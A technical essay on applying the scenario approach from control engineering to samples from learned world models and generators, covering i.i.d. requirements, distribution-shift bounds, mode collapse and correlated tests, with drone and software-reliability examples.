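# Drawing scenario samples from learned and generative world models

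## The scenario bound and what it requires of the samples

The scenario approach is a method from control engineering for testing or designing a system under uncertainty. An engineer who cannot list every condition the system may meet draws some at random, checks the system in each, and derives an upper limit on the probability that it fails in a new condition. Control theorists introduced the method in the mid-2000s, according to *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026). In their work, the conditions usually came from measurements or a hand-written simulator. Machine learning now offers other sources, including neural networks trained to imitate an environment and language models that write test cases. Whether the limit still holds for these sources depends on how they produce their samples.

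A safety specification is a precise rule that a system, such as a controller that steers a drone, either keeps or breaks. The engineer does not know the system's environment exactly. A world model predicts how an environment responds to the system's actions, and a verifier takes the system and one world model and returns pass or fail. A scenario is one sampled environment, or one sampled model of the environment, in which the verifier checks the system. The sampler is the procedure that produces the scenarios, including its random seeds, prompts and settings. The safety claim covers some distribution of environments, the target distribution P. The violation probability V of a controller is the probability that it breaks the specification in a new environment drawn from P.

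In AI safety, this setting is part of a proposal called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of high-stakes AI systems should supply a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over them. The distribution matters because people may be unable to write an accurate model of human users or the world economy by hand. The paper discusses the option of sampling theories of the world from a posterior, the distribution over models that results from updating a prior on data with Bayes' rule. It also ranks verifiers from Level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for humans to check. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A scenario bound comes close to Level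 9 and takes relatively little computation, since the verifier handles only one sampled model at a time, but there is a small probability, written β, that an unlucky draw of scenarios makes the bound false.

### A controller fixed in advance

Suppose the engineer settles on a controller before drawing any scenarios. Its violation probability V is then a definite number, though an unknown one. In one scenario drawn from P the controller passes with probability 1 − V. In N independent scenarios it passes every time with probability (1 − V)^N. If V is larger than some threshold ε, a clean record has probability below (1 − ε)^N. So the engineer picks ε to satisfy

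(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

and, after a clean record, asserts that V is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. For N = 1,000 scenarios and β = 0.001 the smallest such ε is 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.0069. A controller that passes a thousand scenarios without a failure has a violation probability of at most about 0.7%, with 99.9% confidence.

That sentence contains two probabilities, one nested inside the other, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. The inner one, ε, concerns failure in a new environment. The outer one, β, concerns which samples happen to be drawn. Among engineers who test a controller worse than ε in this way, at most one in a thousand will see no failures. The survey also warns that, in safety-critical uses, a positive ε leaves room for rare failures, including catastrophic ones.

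Roughly, ε equals ln(1/β)/N, so lowering β takes far fewer extra scenarios than lowering ε. With N fixed, tightening β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles ε, to 0.0137. With β at one in a thousand, getting ε down to 0.001 takes 6,905 scenarios, and getting it down to one in a million takes about 6.9 million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If each mile counts as an independent test, the formula puts the confidence in that inference at 63%, which is consistent with "probably". Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, recommends setting β as low as 10^−10. He remarks that a bad draw is then so unlikely that the designer should first worry about the other simplifying assumptions in the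 model.

Multiplying the N factors in the derivation requires the scenarios to be independent, meaning that no scenario carries information about another. Using the same factor 1 − V each time requires every scenario to follow P, the distribution that defines V. Scenarios that meet both conditions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) samples from P.

For a fixed controller, the second condition can be relaxed somewhat. If the scenarios are drawn independently from N different distributions, with violation probabilities V₁ to V_N, the probability of seeing no violations is the product of the factors 1 − Vᵢ. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, this product is at most (1 − V̄)^N, where V̄ is the average of the Vᵢ. The bound then holds for the average of the N distributions, which may not be the distribution of interest. Independence cannot be relaxed in the same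 way. If a sampler drew one scenario and returned it a thousand times, a controller would pass with probability 1 − V, the same as in a single test.

### A controller designed on the scenarios

Engineers often build the controller using the same scenarios they test it on. They adjust it until it passes, so passing is no longer the same kind of evidence, because the controller would have passed whichever scenarios were drawn. In the extreme case, a controller stores the right response to each of the N scenarios and fails everywhere else, so it passes every test even though its violation probability is near 1.

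Using the scenarios to choose a controller weakens the guarantee, even when there are finitely many candidates. Suppose an engineer writes down 1,000 candidate controllers, then draws N scenarios and keeps a candidate that passes them all. Any one candidate that fails with probability greater than ε passes all N scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so the probability that at least one such candidate passes is at most 1,000(1 − ε)^N. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, this raises ε from 0.0069 for a single fixed controller to 0.0137. But a controller with continuously adjustable settings has infinitely many candidates, so multiplying by their number gives no useful bound.

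In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, solved this problem for a large class of designs. The engineer chooses d numbers so as to minimise a cost, subject to the requirement that the design be acceptable in every one of the N scenarios. The problem has to be convex, which means that for each scenario any blend of two acceptable designs is itself acceptable. With V now standing for the violation probability of the resulting design, the theorem is

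Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives the bound. For d = 1 the sum has a single term and reduces to (1 − ε)^N. For ten design variables, with N = 1,000 and β = 0.001 as before, ε comes out at about 0.0225, a little over three times the value for a fixed controller.

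The sum in the formula is also the probability that a fixed controller with violation probability ε fails at most d − 1 of N scenarios. Designing a controller with ten variables therefore requires as many scenarios as testing one that was chosen beforehand and fails nine of them, for the same guarantee.

The theorem is possible because very few scenarios shape the final design. Campi and Garatti call a scenario's requirement a support constraint if removing it would change the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. In their geometric example, 1,650 points are drawn in the plane from an unknown distribution, and the goal is to find the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. Three numbers describe a strip (slope, height and half-width), and three points hold it in place. Deleting the other 1,647 would not move it, so those points serve as tests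 of the design. The theorem gives confidence of about 1 − 10^−5 that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. In the same case, the best earlier bound on the probability of error was 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) distinguishes support constraints from active constraints, which the solution satisfies with equality. In convex problems every support constraint is active, but an active constraint may be redundant and therefore not a support constraint. When fewer than d scenarios support the design, the theorem still holds, but its bound is pessimistic. The bound is exact when the number of supporting scenarios is always d.

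The proof for that exact case considers the C(N, d) ways to choose which d of the N positions in the list hold the supporting scenarios. In each case, those d scenarios fix a design with some violation probability α, and the design must satisfy the remaining N − d scenarios, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). This step repeats the argument for the fixed controller, using only the scenarios that did not determine the design. It requires independence, and it requires those scenarios to come from the P that defines α. The proof then gives all C(N, d) cases equal probability. This follows from i.i.d. draws, but this step alone needs only exchangeability, the weaker property that reordering the draws leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Since the cases exhaust the possibilities, their probabilities must add up to 1 at every sample size. This holds only if α is below a with probability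 a^d. Adding up the cases with α > ε then gives the binomial sum.

The theorem does not cover most learned controllers. A neural network is not a convex design, and it may have millions of parameters, far more than there are scenarios. The limit on the number of support constraints does not carry over to non-convex problems either. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) cites an extreme non-convex problem in which every scenario is a support scenario, which reduces the guarantee to the trivial bound that a probability is at most 1.

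Later theory avoids the difficulty by counting the scenarios a decision depends on after the decision has been computed. Carè and colleagues define a support list as a part of the scenario list that would have led the same procedure to the same decision, and that can't be shortened further without changing that decision. The length of the shortest such list, k, then determines ε. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.001, solving their equation gives ε of about 0.0285 for k = 10 and about 0.14 for k = 100, so a design that depends on a tenth of its scenarios still gets a guarantee, though a weak one.

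The design procedure must meet three conditions. The order of the scenarios must not affect the design, adding a scenario that the current design already handles must leave it unchanged, and adding one that it fails must change it. Ordinary neural network training does not meet the second condition, because it adjusts the weights with every example.

When sampling takes little compute, an engineer can more simply tune the controller on one batch of scenarios, freeze it, and test it on a fresh batch. The frozen controller doesn't depend on the new draws, so if it has no failures on 1,000 of them, the bound returns to ε = 0.0069. Carè and colleagues stress the advantage of certifying a controller without a separate test set, which matters most when each scenario is an expensive measurement. With a learned sampler, the fresh batch will usually be the better choice, provided nobody retunes the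 controller after looking at the results.

### Sampled models of a drone's weather

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to whole models of an environment. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses an action in each state, and the next state is random. In a parametric MDP, the transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. The paper's main example is a drone that carries a payload across a valley with obstacles, where the parameters describe how the weather affects flight in different zones. Each day's weather gives one set of parameter values, and the resulting MDP is one scenario.

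The experiment used 5,000 sampled sets of values for the 900 parameters of an MDP with around 10,000 states. For each set, the model checker Storm computed whether some flying strategy would reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. The full run took 9.5 minutes. With all weather conditions equally likely, the resulting bound guaranteed with 99.99% confidence that this specification holds on at least 90.6% of days.

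Some of the sampled days failed the specification, so the formula for zero failures did not apply. Badings and colleagues used a version for k failures, which sets the binomial sum from i = 0 to k equal to β/N. Dividing by N makes it somewhat conservative, because when the specification is fixed beforehand, the number of failures is a binomial count, and the standard confidence limit for such a count uses β itself. They also treat the case in which the engineer looks at the sampled results and then sets the specification's threshold so that every sample passes. That amounts to a design with one variable, and the bound is again 1 − β^(1/N).

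Neither formula contains the number of states or parameters. The other benchmarks, mostly communication protocols, ranged from 272 states to more than 8 million, and the largest runs used 25,000 samples per benchmark. On the biggest model, an earlier, exhaustive method had classified 95% of the parameter space as satisfying or violating the specification. Sampling gave lower bounds for the satisfying and violating parts that added up to 96.4%, each at 99.99% confidence. Larger models made each check slower but did not loosen the bound for a given number of samples and failures. This is the main attraction of the approach for learned world models, which are far too large for exhaustive analysis.

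Badings and colleagues assume that the operator sees the day's weather and may choose a different strategy in each MDP. The 90.6% in the guarantee is therefore the share of days on which a good strategy exists. To certify a single controller, the verifier would have to run it in every sampled MDP.

### What "distribution-free" means

Carè and colleagues describe the theory as distribution-free because the engineer need not know P and the bound holds for every P. Calafiore calls the bound universal for the same reason, since it depends only on N, ε and the number of design variables. Even so, it matters where the scenarios come from.

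The distribution that the scenarios are drawn from matters, even though the theorem holds for every P. P appears twice in the theorem, as the distribution of the N scenarios and in the definition of the violation probability, and "for every P" allows replacing it only in both places at once. If the sampler draws from some other distribution Q, the theorem limits the probability of failure in a new draw from Q. It gives no limit under P unless something else connects Q to P.

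Badings and colleagues repeated the drone analysis with wind that was twice as likely to push the drone north as in any other direction, and then with the same bias towards the west. The guaranteed share of days fell from 90.6% to 77.0% with the northward bias and 76.8% with the westward one. The drone, specification, theorem and sample size were the same throughout. Each figure is a valid bound for the wind distribution used to compute it, so an operator in a valley with strong north-pushing wind who relied on the 90.6% figure would greatly overestimate the guaranteed share.

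Campi and Garatti allow two interpretations of P. It may be the actual probability with which conditions occur, or it may express how much importance the engineer attaches to each. In the second case, the engineer chooses P and can sample from it exactly, so no mismatch arises, but ε becomes a share of the conditions weighted by importance rather than the rate at which failures will happen.

The samples must be independent and come from the right distribution, and either condition can fail without the other. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this distinction for learning theory, whose guarantees assume both conditions. If the data are dependent, the observed error rate may approach the true one more slowly than the theorems state, or never reach it. If new data come from a different distribution, the observed rate estimates the error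 on the original distribution instead of the new one.

A system can also cause the mismatch itself. The textbook's example is a forecast of congestion on a network link, which becomes wrong once operators reroute traffic in response to it. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) models this dependence by letting the distribution, P_x, vary with the decision x in force. With x fixed, its method draws independent scenarios from P_x and finds a new decision y with a guarantee of safety under P_x. Once someone deploys y, the environment follows P_y, so the guarantee covers the deployed decision only if the two distributions agree, for example because y and x are the same.

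### Three questions for a sampler

Badings and colleagues met the i.i.d. condition easily because they had written down the weather distributions and could sample from them with a random-number generator. The condition is harder to meet with data from real systems. Samari and colleagues note that each sample should come from a separate, independent run, which is often slow, costly and disruptive, and that the approach therefore suits simulators best. A learned world model seems to offer a simulator where nobody can write one. It produces as many scenarios as the engineer can pay for, but it has no written distribution, and three questions about it need answers before anyone applies the bound.

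The scenario bound requires the sampler's outputs to follow a fixed distribution Q. If someone changes the prompt halfway through, or chooses the next scenario based on earlier failures, "a new draw" has no settled meaning and the violation probability is undefined.

The distribution Q that the samples come from has to equal the true distribution P, or differ from it by an amount that the engineer can bound and add to ε. Drawing more samples does not reduce this difference, because a larger N only describes Q more precisely.

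Running the sampler N times does not guarantee independent draws. When a procedure builds each scenario by altering the last one, consecutive scenarios resemble each other. Models trained separately on the same data may also all miss the same failure.

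## Which distribution is meant, and what a mismatch costs

The meaning of the 0.7% bound for a controller that passes 1,000 scenarios depends on the target distribution P. P may describe a population of real environments, a belief about one unknown environment, or a declared test. The calculation is the same in all three cases, so an operator cannot tell from the number alone which one applies.

Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) argue in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* that the distribution a decision needs is rarely the one behind the historical data. Their simplest example is a seller ordering stock. If demand has risen since last year, an order based on last year's demand will be too small, however precisely the seller estimated last year's demand. They treat a new operating regime, a posterior and a deliberate stress test as separate cases, each with its own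 distribution.

### Populations, beliefs and declared tests

In the population case, P describes how often real environments occur. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) studies a car park whose manager sells storage in the batteries of parked electric cars. Each scenario records departures and battery capacity over the planning period, such as a day. A violation probability of 0.7% would then mean that the schedule breaks a storage limit on about seven days in a thousand, which the manager can check by counting. The paper allows the records to come from real measurements or from a synthetic model, whose days may follow a different distribution.

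The length of time a violation probability covers also matters. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, calculate that a car with a 0.1% chance of a safety violation in every ten seconds of driving would have one about every three hours. At 0.7% per ten seconds it would have one about every 24 minutes, while at 0.7% per day it would have one about every five months.

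Now suppose a drone will fly in one particular valley whose winds nobody has measured well. The engineer updates a prior on the few measurements available and samples models of the valley from the posterior. P then represents the engineer's belief about the valley, and 0.7% is an upper bound on the total probability, under P, of models in which the controller breaks the specification. The valley is a single fixed environment, so if a thousand identical drones flew there, their controllers would all be suitable or all unsuitable, and the engineer should not expect seven unsuitable ones. Two engineers with different priors can also reach different bounds from the same measurements, each correct for its own P. Dalrymple and colleagues have this kind of target when they discuss sampling theories of the world from a posterior.

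A regulator could instead declare a test distribution, such as wind speeds spread evenly between 0 and 20 metres per second. The 0.7% is then a share of the declared conditions, as with the importance weights that Campi and Garatti allow, and these conditions may be a poor guide to what the drone will meet. The first drone analysis by Badings and colleagues, which treats all weather conditions as equally likely, can be read this way. In a stress test of investment portfolios, Cheng, Zhu and Xie lower every daily return in their test data by 0.001. They present this as a simple diagnostic and do not claim that markets behave this way.

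Some collections of scenarios have no distribution behind them. An engineer might generate 3,000 scenarios, delete the dull ones, add a few remembered accidents and stop at 1,000. Passing them all shows that the controller handles those 1,000 cases, which may be valuable, but a violation probability has no meaning here because there is no distribution from which to draw the next scenario. The engineer could give each item equal weight, but checking the whole list already gives the exact share of failures, so the scenario bound adds nothing. Sampling from the list makes sense only when it is too long to check in full. If the engineer instead applies a fixed rule and rejects every scenario with wind above a stated speed, whatever the test results, the remaining scenarios are still i.i.d. draws, but from Q restricted to lower winds.

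The distinction also affects which controller is best. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, contrast their aim, a policy that works in unseen environments, with earlier work on policies for a fixed, finite set of known environments. For a fixed set, the best policy may need unlimited memory of past events. They warn that such a policy can do very well on the sampled environments and worse on new ones. This is overfitting if the target is a population, but it is not a fault if only the sampled environments matter.

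### A population known only through flight records

Badings and colleagues assume that the engineer knows each sampled environment exactly, as do Rickard and colleagues. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) drop that assumption in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. In their version of the drone example, the engineer knows neither the distribution of weather conditions nor the transition probabilities under any given condition. The engineer has only a set of trajectories, which record what the drone did and where it ended up.

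They draw 600 environments, use half of them to learn a policy, and then freeze it. In each of the other 300, they simulate up to a million flights and count how often an action in a given state led to each possible next state. The counts give an interval for every unknown transition probability, and with probability at least 0.9999 all the intervals contain the true values. An algorithm then finds the policy's success probability under the least favourable values in the intervals. This is a lower bound on the policy's true success probability in that environment, and it holds with probability at least 0.9999 because the intervals do.

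The lowest of the 300 lower bounds on the drone policy's success probability was 0.71. By the theorem, we can be 99% confident that the policy's success probability would be below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of environments. When Schnitzer and colleagues tried the policy in 1,000 fresh environments, its success probability was below 0.71 in 0.3% of them.

The theorem permits a few of the 300 lower bounds to be wrong, without identifying them, and treats those environments as if the engineer had discarded them. This is necessary because all 300 bounds are guaranteed to be correct only with probability 0.9999^300, about 97%, and the whole argument can have at most a 1% chance of error. If the 300 environments had been fully known, the formula for a clean record would have given a bound of 1.5% at the same confidence, so learning them from flights raised the bound by a little over one percentage point.

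This guarantee involves three probabilities, and the one within each environment is easy to overlook. A day on which the drone fails to reach its goal safely on 29% of flights still counts as a pass. For a flight on a new day, the guaranteed chance of success is 0.973 × 0.71, or about 69%. The engineer can raise the 0.71 by ignoring the worst environments in the sample, but this also increases ε. Ignoring five raises ε to 5.2% and ignoring ten raises it to 7.5%, while the observed rates were 2.3% and 5.7%.

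The 300 environments must still be independent draws from P. Taking a drone outside on 300 randomly chosen days can meet this requirement. If a learned model generates the environments instead, they come from the model's distribution Q.

### Three ways to carry a bound from Q to P

Let B be the set of environments in which the controller breaks the specification. The safety claim is about P(B), but the test measures Q(B). Suppose 1,000 i.i.d. draws from Q all pass, so that Q(B) ≤ 0.0069. To conclude anything about P(B), we also need a limit on how much P and Q differ. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about designing a device on a simulator for use in the real world. Three standard inequalities express the limit in different ways.

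The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Since B is an event,

P(B) ≤ Q(B) + TV(P, Q).

With a distance of 0.05, the bound rises from 0.69% to 5.69%. The true failure rate can rise by almost as much, for example if 5% of the target distribution consists of environments that the sampler never produces and the controller fails in all of them.

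The second inequality uses the density ratio dP/dQ, which measures how much more probable an environment is under the target than under the sampler. P(B) is the integral of this ratio over B, weighted by Q. If the ratio never exceeds M, then

P(B) ≤ M · Q(B).

For M = 10 the bound is 6.9%.

A limit on the largest ratio may be too much to ask, and the third inequality needs only a limit on its variance. The chi-squared divergence, χ²(P‖Q), is the variance of the density ratio when environments come from Q. The ratio has mean 1, so its mean square is 1 + χ². P(B) is the average under Q of the ratio multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 inside B and 0 outside. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares, which gives

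P(B) ≤ √(Q(B)(1 + χ²(P‖Q))).

For χ² = 9 this is √0.069, or 26.3%. The formula is loose when the distributions are close, and gives 8.3% even when P = Q and χ² is zero. Subtracting the averages before applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives Q(B) + √(χ² · Q(B)(1 − Q(B))), which reduces to Q(B) when P = Q. At χ² = 9 this lowers the bound only slightly, from 26.3% to 25.5%.

All three inequalities hold for every set B, so they also apply to a controller designed on the scenarios, once the appropriate scenario theorem has bounded Q(B). They involve no further sampling and leave the confidence at 99.9%.

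The best inequality to use depends on the mismatch. Suppose the sampler produces weather for the whole year, but the drone flies only on the windiest tenth of days. The density ratio is 10 on those days and 0 on the rest, so M = 10, χ² = 9 and the total variation distance is 0.9. The second inequality gives 6.9%, the third gives 26.3%, and the first gives a useless 90.7%. When a sampler never produces a small part of the target, total variation is the only one of the three measures that stays finite.

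More scenarios reduce only Q(B). The table assumes a clean record throughout and treats the three limits as separate assumptions.

| Scenarios | Bound on Q(B) | P(B) if distance is 0.05 | P(B) if M = 10 | P(B) if χ² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 5.69% | 6.9% | 26.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 5.07% | 0.69% | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 5.01% | 0.069% | 2.6% |

With M = 10, restoring the original bound of 0.69% takes ten times as many scenarios. With χ² = 9, it takes about 1.45 million scenarios. With a total variation distance of 0.05, no number of scenarios is enough, because the bound never falls below 5%.

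An engineer rarely knows any of these quantities for a learned sampler and has to estimate them from real data. The density ratio can be very large in the rare conditions where failures tend to occur. In 2021, Cheng, Murray and Burdick fitted models of human driving to recorded trajectories from German highways. They made the task easy by training on trajectories that closely resembled the test cases and telling the models which lane each driver was heading for. A Gaussian model was reasonable for events with probability 1% or more, but the fitted models often misjudged the probability of rarer events by several orders of magnitude. After 1,000 clean scenarios, any M above 145 pushes the bound in the second inequality above 1, which makes it useless.

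When P is a belief, a mismatch can begin in the prior. Cheng, Zhu and Xie show that if a generative model differs from the true prior by at most δ in total variation, the resulting posteriors differ by at most 2κδ, plus any error from the numerical sampler. The factor κ depends on the data and the true prior. One valid choice is the largest likelihood that any model gives the data, divided by the average likelihood under the prior. This ratio grows when the data were improbable beforehand, so surprising data can magnify an error in the prior. With δ = 0.01 and κ = 5, the posteriors could differ by 0.1, which would add ten percentage points to the bound.

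### Small shifts need a safety margin

A simulator may be slightly wrong everywhere, for instance by making every gust a little too weak. If no simulated gust exactly matches a real one, the total variation distance is 1, however small the error. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, accounts for how far apart the environments are. It is the smallest average distance that Q's probability mass must move to turn Q into P. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes a limit on this distance as a transportation budget.

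A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit P(B). Suppose a controller fails whenever the wind exceeds 10 metres per second, the sampler always produces a wind of 9.99, and the real wind is always 10.01. The distance is 0.02 metres per second, yet Q(B) = 0 and P(B) = 1. A controller that passes every sampled scenario by a small margin can fail when conditions shift slightly.

The remedy is a stricter test. The verifier passes a scenario only if the controller works in every environment within some distance R of it. Let B_R be the set of environments that fail this test, and W the Wasserstein distance. Campi and colleagues prove that

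P(B) ≤ Q(B_R) + W/R.

The proof pairs draws from Q with draws from P so that the average distance within a pair is W, or as close to W as one likes. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction W/R of the pairs are more than R apart. In any other pair, if the controller fails in the real environment, the sampled one lies within R of a failure and so belongs to B_R. In the wind example, a margin of 1 metre per second would put the sampled wind of 9.99 in B_R.

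The margin R has to be large compared with the shift W. For W/R to add only one percentage point to the bound, R must be 100 times W. But a larger R makes the test harder to pass, so Q(B_R) grows. Campi and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 500 points drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 1. The design is the smallest convex region containing the points, and a new point violates it if it falls outside, which happens about 5% of the time on average. They then allow a Wasserstein shift of 0.001. Moving probability mass from just inside the region's edge to just outside raised the violation probability to 11.8%. The bound, at 99.9% confidence, was 20.9%. To find it, they tried 30 values of R and divided β by 30 to correct for the search. At the best value, R = 0.023, W/R accounts for 4.3 percentage points of the bound, and the stricter test accounts for the rest.

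*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) uses the same result to find regions that should contain a system's whole trajectory. Pantazis and Chong tested the regions on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly shifted distribution, and the violation rates stayed below the bound. They caution that the added term can become large for a very different distribution unless the designer chooses a new R.

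A generator may be slightly wrong in most environments and badly wrong in a few. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for both. If all but a share ρ of the probability mass moves by at most R between distributions Q and P, then P(B) ≤ Q(B_R) + ρ for any set B, where B_R contains every point within R of B. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) discusses this distance and sets safety margins for a simulated car using samples from a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns noise into data. The car had to avoid two moving obstacles, and the margins around their predicted paths were meant to contain the true paths at least 90% of the time. When the car planned its route only once, at the start, using uncorrected samples led to safety violations. Widening the margins to cover the worst shift between the generator and the test environment kept coverage at the 90%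 target in all ten environments. Constant replanning also reduced collisions, even where coverage fell short, so a mismatch in the scenarios does not always lead to an accident.

### Regions that the sampler rarely or never reaches

A learned sampler can also match the target closely in most places but underrepresent one kind of environment. Suppose the controller fails only on days with sudden downdraughts, which make up 2% of the target and 0.01% of the sampler's output. The probability that a thousand draws from the sampler include no such days is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. In that case the controller records no failures, and the certified bound on its failure probability is 0.69%, roughly a third of the true 2%. The scenario theorem is still correct, because Q(B) is 0.01%. With a thousand draws from P, the probability of seeing no failures would have been about two in a billion.

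The transfer inequalities give very different bounds here. If the sampler is otherwise accurate, the total variation distance is 0.0199 and the first bound is 2.68%, not far above the true value. The density ratio on the neglected days is 200, so the second bound is 138%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. The chi-squared divergence is about 4, and the third bound is 18.5%.

Mode collapse can create such a gap even when every kind of scenario keeps a nonzero probability. Suppose two kinds of day have target probabilities of 98% and 2%, and a sampler favours typical outputs by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them. The rare kind falls to 0.04%, and a thousand draws have a 66% chance of missing it. If the sampler cubes the probabilities instead, the rare kind falls to 0.0009% and the chance of missing it rises to 99%. Every generated day may look realistic, so inspecting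 the outputs one by one will not expose the problem. Generators can lose modes because of how developers train them and how users sample from them.

More draws eventually help with a down-weighted region. In the downdraught example, about 69,000 draws from the sampler give a 99.9% chance of at least one failure, compared with 342 draws from P. The engineer would then know about the downdraughts and could improve the controller. But the failure rate in the sample would still suggest a risk of about 0.01%. Correcting that estimate requires weighting each of these failures by the density ratio, which is 200 here.

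If the sampler never produces a downdraught, M and χ² are both infinite. No number of draws will reveal the failure, and there are no failures to reweight. Total variation still gives a bound. If a sampler omits a share m of the target and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, P(B) is at most m + (1 − m)Q(B). With m = 0.02 and 1,000 clean scenarios, the bound is 2.7%, and more scenarios can never bring it below 2%. The engineer has to know m to use this formula and can't learn it from the sampler's output. A thousand clean draws are certain if the sampler never produces downdraughts and 90% likely if they make up 0.01% of its output, so telling the two cases apart takes far more draws or outside evidence, such as records of real flights.

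## What dependence and shared errors do to the bound

A sampler can follow the target distribution exactly and still supply almost no evidence if its draws are dependent. In the extreme case, it returns N copies of one draw, which amount to a single test. If the violation probability is 1%, a thousand copies show no violations 99% of the time, while a thousand independent draws show none only 0.004% of the time. The only valid bound for the copies is the one for a single scenario, which at 99.9% confidence is a uselessly high ε = 0.999.

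Engineers who test software for nuclear plants face the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that covers the range between independent tests and exact copies. Each test fails with probability x, and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. All n tests pass with probability

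(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability of a clean record is (1 − x)^n. If λ = 1, the tests are exact copies and the probability is 1 − x. With x = 0.01 and n = 1,000, it is 0.6% at λ = 0.5 and 36% at λ = 0.9. Their example is a safety system at the Sizewell B power station in Britain, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 passes give 99% confidence in that target. If λ = 1, a system that narrowly misses the target passes any number of tests with probability about 0.9999.

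In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who only suspects that tests are dependent. They work out the lowest confidence in the target that is consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero. A system with a small but positive failure rate will eventually fail if its tests are independent, but it may pass forever if they are perfectly correlated, so a very long clean record starts to favour correlation. If the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, the confidence levels off instead of falling to zero. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and 5% for positive dependence, it levels off at about 93%.

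Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary reasons for an undeserved clean record. The test cases may be too easy, or the program that checks the results may miss failures. In scenario testing, that program is the verifier, and an error in it affects all N scenarios, however good the sampler is.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose again that a drone's controller fails only in sudden downdraughts, which occur on 2% of days. An engineer trains a generator of weather scenarios on flight logs. With probability 1/2 the logs contain no downdraughts, and the generator then never produces any. Otherwise it produces them at the correct rate of 2%. Averaged over the possible logs, each draw exposes the failure with probability 0.01.

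The probability that a thousand draws all pass is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^1000, or about 0.5. Independent draws with the same average failure rate would all pass with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Assuming independence therefore understates the probability by a factor of more than 11,000. More draws can't bring the true probability below 0.5.

The correlation between any two draws is only about 0.01, which is the variance of the failure rate across logs (0.0001) divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result (0.0099). An engineer who estimated it from pairs of draws might well dismiss it.

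Errors are correlated when several sampled models make the same mistakes, and so miss the same failure. Researchers have measured such errors among neural networks and among language models. Possible causes include shared training data, a shared architecture, and shared faulty physics code.

The draws in this example are exchangeable, since reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of pass-or-fail results is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences (*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, 2024). We can therefore describe the sampler as first drawing a hidden factor θ at random, then drawing all the scenarios independently from a distribution Q_θ. In the drone example, θ is the set of flight logs.

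De Finetti treated exchangeability as a judgement about information, according to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024). Someone who sees no information in the order of the draws regards them as exchangeable, whatever physical process produced them. An engineer can reasonably judge an unfamiliar generator's outputs to be exchangeable without believing that they are independent. After seeing 500 scenarios pass, the engineer will be more confident than before that the next one will pass.

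A long run of draws contains only one value of θ. *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (2026) notes that estimating the distribution of the hidden factor takes several exchangeable sequences. The engineer therefore has to collect new logs and train new generators, because a million more scenarios from the old generator give no information about how often logs lack downdraughts.

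### Dependence or a wrong distribution

There are two ways to account for the missing downdraughts. If the engineer averages over the logs that might have been collected, the draws are dependent and their average failure rate is 1%. If the engineer holds the actual logs fixed, the generator has a fixed distribution Q_θ. It produces i.i.d. draws from Q_θ when run with fresh random numbers each time, so the scenario bound applies in full. When the logs contain no downdraughts, the certified limit of 0.69% is correct for Q_θ, and the error comes from the distance between Q_θ and P.

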